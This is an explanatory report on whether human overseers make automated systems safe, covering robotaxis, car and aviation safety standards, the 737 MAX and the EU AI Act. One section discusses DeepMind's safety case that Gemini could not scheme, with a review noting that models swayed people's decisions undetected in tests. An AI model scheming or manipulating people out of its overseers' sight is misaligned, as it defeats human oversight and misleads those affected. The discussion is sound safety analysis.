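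For the same reason, the trial does not show that the radiologists in the AI group were good overseers. A programme might find even more cancers if radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's marks. The trial also does not show that the software could work alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Robotaxis without a driver

Waymo's cars come closest to the last row of the table, because nobody on board or at a remote desk watches for their mistakes. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

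This is the best evidence that a machine can reduce harm without an attentive person in charge. The gap is large, and minor flaws in the comparison seem unlikely to explain all of it. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. An average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or on the phone, so the advantage over a sober and attentive driver would presumably be smaller. For most people sharing the road with a robotaxi, though, the alternative is an average driver.

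Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to give a precise estimate of their death rate. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, Waymo could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads as a whole. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. A car that avoids most low-speed collisions could still be as likely as a person to make a rare mistake at high speed.

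An injury count also leaves out other kinds of harm and danger, such as when one Waymo passed a school bus in Austin and another held up an ambulance in San Francisco. Waymo could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still do worse around school buses, as Koopman's rough estimate suggests.

The comparison is between driverless cars and human drivers, so it also doesn't cover partly automated cars, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road. Such a car can have software far less reliable than Waymo's and a driver far less attentive than one who is doing the driving, which puts it in the middle row of the table. To show that it is safer, its makers would need evidence from their own cars and the people who drive them.

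## What do safety standards assume about the operator?

Until a system has been in service long enough to have an accident record, engineers have to estimate its risk, often with an allowance for a person who notices a fault and deals with it. Car makers call this allowance controllability, and chemical companies count it as a protection layer. In aviation it can be an unstated part of the judgement about how serious a failure would be. If the person helps less than the engineers assumed, the rest of the system is not safe enough to make up for it.

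### Controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and rate each resulting hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is an estimate of how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once the hazard arises.

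Together these determine a rating from A to D, which sets how rigorously the company must guard against the hazard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a simple rule for finding the rating by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

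Suppose the system that keeps a car in its lane cuts out at high speed. Somebody could die (S3), and cars spend a lot of time at high speed (E4). The rating then depends on controllability.

| Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

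The failure is the same in all three rows, and only the engineers' confidence in the driver changes. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists failed brake lights as a typical B hazard and an airbag that goes off by mistake as a D. Schildbach puts the target for dangerous random hardware faults at 100 per billion hours for B and 10 for D. Engineers who have more confidence in the driver can therefore allow the electronics to fail ten times as often.

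In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US car safety regulator, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) rated five hazards of a generic lane-centring system that relied on the driver to watch the road. Unexpected loss of lane centring was rated B if the driver was engaged in driving and D if not. The ratings for three other hazards rose in the same way. The fifth hazard, steering too sharply, was rated D even with an engaged driver.

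Becker and colleagues allowed the lower ratings only for systems designed to ensure that the driver stays engaged. Ford's BlueCruise seems unlikely to have qualified, because a driver could satisfy its monitor by looking at the road only briefly.

Controllability is also hard to measure. The standard's guidance roughly equates C1 with at least 99% of drivers avoiding harm, C2 with at least 90%, and C3 with fewer than 90%. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm, a company would have to test about 299 drivers without a failure, and to show the same for 90% it would have to test 29. The drivers would also have to be as inattentive as real owners after months of uneventful journeys, which is difficult to arrange in a test.

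Safety analyses sometimes rely on the driver in ways that the controllability scale doesn't show. Engineers have to define a safe state for each system to enter when it fails. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that for steering and brakes, the safe state is often an immediate return to manual control. If the power steering motor fails, for example, the car can switch off the assistance and turn on a warning light, and the driver has to pull harder on the wheel. But if the lane-centring system was steering through that motor while the driver looked elsewhere, nobody is steering, and the car would need another way to turn, such as braking the wheels on one side.

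A company that adds automation to an existing car therefore has to reassess parts that were adequate before. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) warns that these parts will receive stricter ratings than they were designed for, which raises costs.

### Rating a car with no driver

Becker and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in ISO 26262 on controllability in automated vehicles. They used C3 throughout for cars that need no human fallback, and Schildbach expects this to be the general result. This seems the cautious choice, because C3 requires the most rigour.

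But C3 is the highest class on the scale, and it covers both a hazard that 85% of drivers would escape and one that nobody would. Suppose a fault of the first kind occurs 100 times. About 15 cases end in harm with drivers, but all 100 do if the drivers are removed and nothing replaces them. A hazard already rated D stays at D, so the rating does not reflect this nearly sevenfold increase in harm.

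There is also some confusion about whose reactions count. Becker and colleagues quote a definition that covers everyone involved, including passengers and people near the car. Under that definition, a company could, strangely, take credit for pedestrians who jump out of a driverless car's way.

### The operator as a protection layer

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. A trained operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards, and analysts typically assume it fails one time in ten.

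For example, suppose the controller that stops a petrol tank from overfilling fails once in ten years. An alarm then tells the operator to close a valve. If the operator does not, an automatic trip closes it, and the trip fails once in 100 times. The expected frequency of an overflow is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

If that is the most the company will tolerate, the table shows how reliable the trip must be as the operator becomes less dependable.

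| Operator fails | Trip may fail at most |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 500 |
| Every time, or there is no operator | 1 time in 1,000 |

Removing the operator means the trip has to be ten times more reliable. That usually requires duplicate sensors and valves, and more frequent testing.

Assuming that the operator fails one time in ten is fairly modest, but analysts generally want a clear alarm, a specific action, training, and enough time to act before they assume even that. They should not assume this rate if the alarm is likely to arrive during an alarm flood, as at Milford Haven.

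The alarm must also be independent of whatever went wrong. Suppose half of the controller's failures come from a stuck gauge that also silences the alarm. The operator then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55% of all failures, and the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 10,000. A similar failure occurred at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling, the alarms that depended on it did not sound, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

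This method is the most explicit in this section about the operator, because its calculation includes a separate number for them. Anyone who proposes leaving the control room unstaffed can see which number has to change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers classify each failure by how serious its effects would be, and that classification sets how rare the failure has to be. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than about once in a billion and must not result from a single fault. The classification takes the pilots' likely response into account, so a potentially fatal failure can be classified as major if the maker is confident that pilots will handle it.

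Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It acted on the reading from a single sensor at a time. Boeing classified unwanted activation in normal flight as a major hazard. Its engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, pull back on the controls and correct it with the trim switches on the control column. They also assumed that, if the problem continued, pilots would follow an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving.

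The sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and gave false readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor, but at their speed they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

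Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the nose-down movement and not the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, the bad sensor also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and produced warnings about unreliable speed and altitude, so the pilots had to find the one problem that mattered among several alarms. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds, but a US House of Representatives committee later reported that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

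The assumption that crews would handle the fault had some basis, since the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash met the same fault, cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. But not all crews manage this, so expecting it of them is a poor reason to rely on one sensor.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for controlling a process safely, based on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, feedback about its state, and a working model of how it behaves. The MAX pilots had the goal, but their feedback was confusing, and before the first crash they lacked a proper model because Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals. At high speed, the Ethiopian crew also lost much of their ability to act. Attributing this to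 pilot error would leave out most of what an engineer could have changed.

Boeing's redesign relied less on the pilots. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up.

### Malfunctions, gaps and the "given" environment

In each of these cases, engineers relied on a person to respond to a fault that the engineers had anticipated. Koopman and Widen argue that the standards also leave the operator to handle many problems that engineers never listed, and they trace this to the standards' definitions.

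ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. This implies that a car that does exactly what its designers intended is safe. But the Ford in San Antonio hit a stopped car that its cruise control was designed to ignore, and it is hard to call that a malfunction under these definitions.

A second standard, ISO 21448, fills part of this gap. It covers the safety of the intended function, including hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by technology that is not capable enough, such as a sensor that cannot tell a stopped car from a road sign. Developers look for dangerous situations, fix what they find, and repeat until the remaining risk is reasonable.

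Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of these situations before release, because there may be a huge number of very rare hazards. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It would then meet a strange event of some kind about every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would turn up about 100 strange events, and fixing the problems they revealed would still leave about 99% of the kinds unaddressed. Human drivers face the same variety but can often work out what to do on the spot.

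The third problem concerns where a system operates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard requires the safety case to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, uses much the same wording.

The word "given" leaves open who keeps the system in that environment. Traditionally the operator did this, like the turboprop pilot watching for severe ice. A driverless car must itself avoid setting off in unsuitable conditions and cope with a downpour that wasn't forecast. It must also detect when it has left the conditions it was built for, which may be the hardest part. Koopman and Widen point out that if the training data contained too few people in yellow clothes, the software might not recognise a construction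 worker in yellow as a person. It would then have no particular signal that it was outside those conditions.

The equivalent for medical devices is "intended use". The standard for managing their risks, ISO 14971, distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a clinician is usually there to keep a device within its intended use. An autonomous device has to do more of this itself. For example, the retinal screening software IDx-DR rejects poor photographs, but presumably somebody at the clinic still has to check that the patient is eligible.

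These criticisms describe what the operator used to do better than they explain why robotaxis have gone wrong. Koopman and Widen list many incidents, including a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, but they do not show that better definitions would have changed how the developers behaved, and a company can miss a hazard whatever its standards call it. Some of the narrowness is also deliberate, because ISO 26262 was meant to cover only one part of safety. Koopman and Widen accept that it might keep more restrictive terms, as long as those terms do not hinder developers who use broader ones.

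### Can the existing terms be stretched?

Engineers could keep old terms such as controllability and interpret them more broadly, as some already do. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or reduce a hazard.

A driver is separate from the car's electronics, so it makes some sense to hold the electronics to a lower standard when the driver can cope with a failure. Counting the car's own software in the driver's place is risky, because the company can claim good controllability, get a lower rating, and then build that same software to the lower standard. ISO 26262 does let two redundant parts share a requirement at lower ratings, but as Schildbach explains, they must be sufficiently independent.

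*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) offers a much more careful version that splits controllability into two parts. Transferability is the car's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, and predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. Several of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company.

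Shinde and colleagues' best idea is to compare the fallback a company designed with the one its evidence supports. A truck may have redundant computers and brakes that should let it pull on to the hard shoulder after any single fault, but if the shoulder is blocked, it may only be able to stop in its lane. They would have the company report that gap for each type of fault and set of conditions, along with the uncertainty in the fallback's success rate. This is far more informative than giving every hazard a C3. However, the thresholds for what counts as good enough aren't settled yet and could end up strict or lax.

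Koopman and Widen object to stretching because a company that mainly wants to comply will choose the cheapest reading, and outside guidance will not stop it. They think a standard should state its meaning directly. Their objection seems right for the loose version, where "or system" can mean almost anything. It is weaker against Shinde and colleagues, who define their terms and ask for specific evidence.

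Even the careful version covers only some of the operator's work. Shinde and colleagues require a fallback to create no new hazards for occupants or other road users. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance might pass, because the patient waiting at home is neither. Extending controllability can replace the driver's reaction to a fault, but the driver's judgement about fire engines and school buses needs some other home. (Koopman and Widen propose replacement definitions for this purpose, which the next section takes up.)

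### The same assumption in an AI safety case

AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It argued partly that employees under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need to hide its actions as well as the best humans can, and tests suggested that Gemini could not.

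*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months. One of the main objections was "unjustified reliance on human oversight". DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. It also offered little evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

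The reviewers found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and nobody had to hide anything. But if an honest mistake can pass a company's checks, sabotage might not need much stealth.

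Barrett and colleagues also doubted that overseeing an AI is like overseeing an employee. An AI can work too fast and produce too much for anyone to review, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

DeepMind had not said how much rigour its safety case needed, so the reviewers used the car industry's three scales. They judged severity to be high and exposure substantial, particularly if staff across Google used the model. Controllability was uncertain, because scheming is by definition hard to detect. A car system with that combination of ratings would need the strictest treatment.

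The review does not show that oversight at DeepMind would fail. It was written with little contact with the company and could not establish whether the safety case had influenced any decision to deploy the model. DeepMind had itself raised several of the same doubts, including that AI might get weaker oversight than people do. But it left them unresolved, and the safety case's conclusion still depended on the overseers.

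## What must the design do once no attentive operator is there?

A driverless car still encounters fires, floods and school buses, and somebody has to decide in advance how it should respond. Koopman and Widen sort the work that drivers used to do into four areas: handling events that nobody listed, staying within the system's operational limits, not causing trouble for other road users, and obeying legal and ethical limits. Remote assistants can do some of this work, but a company that wants to run many cars with few people has to build most of it into the cars.

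### Events that nobody listed

In 2023 a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected both halves, but the software tracked the front half and ignored the back.

Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar conditions, which compares sensor readings with the software's training data and raises a flag when they differ too much. Its sensitivity is hard to set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets ten strange scenes in 100,000 miles and the detector flags nine of them. If it also flags an ordinary scene every 1,000 miles, it will raise 109 flags, of which 100 are false. Cars that stopped at every flag would block traffic unnecessarily 100 times. A less sensitive detector would miss more of the strange scenes.

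Even a good detector will miss a dangerous scene that looks ordinary. The software may treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic. One robotaxi dragged such tape down the street along with fallen power lines.

Another safeguard is an independent checker, a simpler program that examines each path the main controller proposes and brakes if the path breaks a basic rule. It should preferably have its own computer and sensors. One rule might be that the car must always be able to stop before any solid object in its path, whatever the object is. At 40 mph, a car that brakes hard after half a second's delay needs about 32 metres to stop. A checker with this rule would probably have stopped the robotaxi before it hit the bus, because the sensors had detected the bus's back half. In Tempe, it would not have mattered whether the software classified Elaine Herzberg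 as a vehicle or as "other", though the checker would still have had to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

A checker can be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its properties mathematically. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants at a research seminar thought such proofs would probably never be feasible for neural networks, but would be useful for the monitors and "safety wrappers" around them. The proofs hold only if the surroundings match what the engineers assumed.

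A checker also catches only violations of the rules it contains. Like a human check, it adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests if the same conditions, such as glare, blind both it and the main controller.

A strict checker that brakes for plastic bags creates a hazard, because the driver behind may not stop in time. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The law might blame the other driver every time, but Koopman and Widen would count all of these crashes against the fleet's safety record, which seems right if needless braking causes them.

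### Closed freeway lanes

A closed lane is often empty, so a checker that detects only obstacles would let a car drive into it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area.

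Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*). On 16 June it began updating the recalled cars to recognise construction zones and stay out of them, and it returned to freeways on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in construction zones. Waymo then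 took its cars off freeways in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also recalled all 4,488 of them, though it had no permanent fix.

The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. There were 13 known entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update helped.

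Waymo attributed the spring incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). These faults need different remedies, because better detection would not stop a car that recognises a closure but enters it anyway to avoid another hazard. An earlier recall also involved a failure to respond properly to a detected hazard. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

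To enforce its own limits, a car has to recognise a limit, give it enough weight against other dangers, and reach safety if it has already crossed that limit. The last task may be the least settled, because Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar found no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable while a system is leaving the conditions it was built for.

In the meantime, Waymo itself restricted where and when its cars could drive. It responded to the flood risk by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps, according to NHTSA, and to the risk from construction zones by taking its cars off freeways altogether. Such restrictions are the most reliable remedy, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But they are possible only once somebody knows about the danger, and they also prevent all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

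### When stopping is the hazard

A driverless car usually stops when it cannot find a safe way to continue. In San Francisco, emergency workers reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, often because a car had stopped this way without hitting anything. The fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but they still count them as a safety problem because blocked fire engines arrive late and dealing with a robotaxi takes firefighters away from the fire. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

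Stopping in the lane reduces the car's own risk of a collision but can delay an ambulance, increasing the risk to the patient waiting for it. Designers can provide better fallbacks, such as pulling over or driving on to a car park. These take longer, and the car needs working sensors, steering and power throughout. Designers therefore add redundancy, meaning duplicate parts that let the car keep driving after one fails.

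Suppose a car has two driving computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and it needs one minute to reach a safe place after one fails. If the failures are unrelated, the second computer will fail during that minute only about once in three billion hours of driving. But two computers with the same software bug could fail together, and duplicate parts inside the car do not help when the fault is outside it. In 2023 a line of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because people at a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network.

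No single manoeuvre is always safest. In an example that Koopman and Widen base on a 2022 crash, a robotaxi turning across traffic realised that an oncoming car was not going to slow down. It made an emergency stop in that car's lane, and the two collided. In another case, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but still hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The first car should not have stopped where it did, and the second should have stayed where it was. (Insulin pumps present a similar choice, since stopping the flow prevents an overdose but leaves the patient without insulin.)

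Koopman and Widen doubt that one company's engineers can analyse every effect their cars might have on a city. They suggest simple rules of behaviour instead. For example, a car would have to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if its software detects no risk of a crash. It might also have to avoid any street where another robotaxi is stuck. Such rules are easier to write and test than a forecast of traffic around a fire. But somebody has to think of each rule, and a car that applies one without exception could drive onto a crowded pavement to leave its lane.

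### School buses and stop signs

The law already contains many such rules, and Waymo has struggled with one that most drivers know. In December 2025 it recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had already received a software update by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

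An engineer could put the rule into an independent checker, so that the car cannot move while a stop arm is out, whatever the main controller or a remote assistant proposes. The checker would still have to recognise the bus and keep track of it, even if something briefly blocked the view. In another of Waymo's recalls, the cars did not always stay stopped after a police officer's hand signal, and one had a collision after something briefly hid the officer.

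Rules can also conflict. In describing the school bus defect, Waymo mentioned features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so features meant to obey one rule may have contributed to breaking another.

Tesla deliberately broke a traffic rule by programming cars to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, then recalled them to remove the feature. Koopman and Widen would forbid rolling stops even if a study showed that they prevented rear-end collisions and reduced total harm. They would have a company that dislikes a traffic law ask the government to change it. This is a reasonable default, since a company that could ignore laws based on its own calculations would be hard to hold to any of them. But Koopman and Widen also accept that drivers sometimes have to depart from normal practice to let an ambulance through, so someone will have to write exceptions for such cases.

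### Counting failures after release

If designers cannot anticipate everything, they have to find out what they missed. UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, requires companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case remain true in service. If one claim is that cars do not enter closed lanes, the indicator is the number of times they do.

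An indicator is most useful if the company decides beforehand at what number it will act. If Waymo had resumed freeway driving in June on the condition that any further entry into a closed lane would suspend it again, its cars would have been off the freeways before 9 November. Suspending at the first repeat may be too strict for minor faults, but it seems reasonable for a fault that endangers road workers and recurs a few months after a repair.

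The safety case also has to change as evidence comes in and the software is updated. Participants in Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar wanted tools that would make some of these changes automatically, but found that companies and industries do not share a common structure for safety cases.

Monitoring cannot prevent the first accident of a given kind. It can also miss the failures that matter most, because a car that does not recognise a closed lane will not record that it has entered one, so the company also needs reports from road crews, police and the public. A good safety record may give no warning of a failure that affects hundreds of cars at once, such as the San Francisco power cut or, as Koopman and Widen point out, a faulty software update.

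### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to include all this. The table compares the core terms in ISO 26262 with their proposals.

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or loss | Injury or damage to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and harmful effects on society, whoever is to blame |
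| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to those affected |
| Safety constraint | Not among the core terms | A limit that the requirements of those affected place on risk or on anything else about the system |
| Safe or acceptable | No unreasonable risk | The system meets all its safety constraints, as its safety case shows |

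They also remove the words "for a given application in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. The company then has to argue that the car will be acceptably safe wherever it ends up, including outside its operational limits. The company can still assign a human operator to enforce those limits, but it has to state this in the safety case.

Under the ISO terms, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine because it cannot determine how to proceed has arguably worked as its designers intended and injured nobody. The proposed terms would count the delay as a loss and 74 such delays as a pattern of losses. With a constraint against obstructing emergency crews, those terms would also make the car's safety unacceptable until the company dealt with the delays.

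The change affects how the parts add up. A company that looks only at total harm can make up for a weakness in one place with an improvement in another. With constraints, the system has to pass every test separately:

- total deaths per mile are no higher than with human drivers
- pedestrian deaths per mile are no higher than with human drivers
- obstructions of emergency crews stay below an agreed number
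- the car does not pass a school bus that is loading children

A design that does much better than the first constraint requires still fails if it violates the fourth. Koopman and Widen keep average risk as one of the constraints but argue that it is not enough.

### Half the deaths, twice as many pedestrians

The most extreme example is a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. The table applies this to an invented country with 1,000 road deaths a year.

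| | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 | −700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |

The automated cars are clearly better on total deaths, but they fail a constraint that no group of road users may be worse off, which a European Commission ethics report recommended in 2020.

The argument for judging the cars by total deaths is that the 700 people they save matter as much as the 200 additional pedestrians they kill. Rejecting the cars is also a choice, and it leaves those 700 to die. Someone who did not know whether they would be on foot or in a car would have good reason to choose the system with half the deaths.

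But people often do know. Someone who can't afford a car, or is too young to drive one, would bear more of the new risk and get less of the benefit. The total also doesn't show whether the additional deaths are avoidable. Suppose slowing the cars near pedestrians would bring pedestrian deaths back to 200 and raise other deaths from 100 to 150, reducing the total to 350. A company judged only on keeping total deaths below 1,000 would have little reason to look for this improvement, but the constraint would force it to.

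The hard case is when no such improvement exists. Koopman and Widen say that the outcome would be "problematic for some stakeholders". That is more a prediction about who would object than an argument that the objectors are right. Their legal argument is better. If a driver runs a red light and kills someone, having saved lives elsewhere is no excuse in court, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer driver differently. That settles who should answer for a particular death, but a government deciding whether to allow the technology still has to consider the other 700.

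### What waiting costs

According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found in a 2017 modelling study that allowing automated cars on the road when they are somewhat better than human drivers would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement.

The size of this cost depends on how much driving the cars would do. At the American average of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over the 270 million miles in Waymo's crash comparison, so keeping the cars off the road for all of those miles would have cost about three lives at most, plus a larger number of injuries. Now suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of all American driving and halve its death rate. With about 40,000 road deaths a year, each year of delay would cost about 2,000 lives. Strict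 constraints are therefore cheap while a fleet is small and can become very expensive later. (Delay also costs something that this estimate leaves out, because companies improve their software partly through experience on the road.)

This favours expanding in stages, as Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in road crashes, proposed in June 2026. Under its proposal, cars that are, for example, two or four times as safe as human drivers could operate in supervised pilots. Full commercial use would require them to be ten times as safe on average and no worse than human drivers in any type of area or conditions where they operate. Changing Lanes, whose writer contributed to the proposal and endorses it, argues that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard or comes close. The Waymo figures it quotes would meet that standard for serious-injury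 crashes (94% fewer) but not for injury crashes (82% fewer).

Average risk is also harder to measure than it looks. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so the choice of roads can create or hide a large difference in death rates. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's automatic emergency braking prevents so many crashes that the car beats the national average even though its automated driving makes it more dangerous. In one analysis they cite, early users of an automated driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. When they wrote, robotaxi companies had driven only about one to three million miles each. Waymo's much longer record has since weakened their objection for injuries, but not for deaths.

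### Who sets the constraints?

Constraints such as "never worse for any group" are also hard to measure, and somebody has to define the groups. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator tests each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off by luck. Smaller groups also have fewer crashes to count, so a real problem may not show up for years. Changing Lanes suggests judging each area by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal acts such as passing a school bus, all of which are much more common than deaths.

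Other constraints are too vague to test. Koopman and Widen's definition allows for ethical and equity concerns, such as whether companies should test immature cars in poor neighbourhoods. They note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district of San Francisco. That is concerning, but the district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, and a testable constraint would need a limit on the number of incidents acceptable there.

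Koopman and Widen's definitions do not settle whose requirements count when people disagree. If every affected group can impose a constraint, any of them can block a system that would save many lives. If the company chooses the constraints, it can pick ones it already meets.

A public authority seems the better choice to set limits that protect people outside the car, because it can weigh the drawbacks of delay against the interests of those who bear the risk. It should probably set a few measurable limits before a fleet expands. Governments have started to do this, mostly after problems began. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor was calling for fines on driverless cars that impede emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). By October, California had adopted a rule penalising companies whose robotaxis block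 emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Thirty minutes is far too long for someone in cardiac arrest, but a company can at least tell whether it has met the limit, and the state can shorten it.

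## Can the human oversight that laws require be made to work?

Governments can limit what a machine does, as California has done with robotaxis that block emergency crews, or they can require a person to oversee it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. If people monitor reliable machines as poorly as the experiments suggest, a company could obey such a law without making anyone safer.

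### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The supplier has to build in the necessary measures or specify them for the organisation that will use the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

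- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

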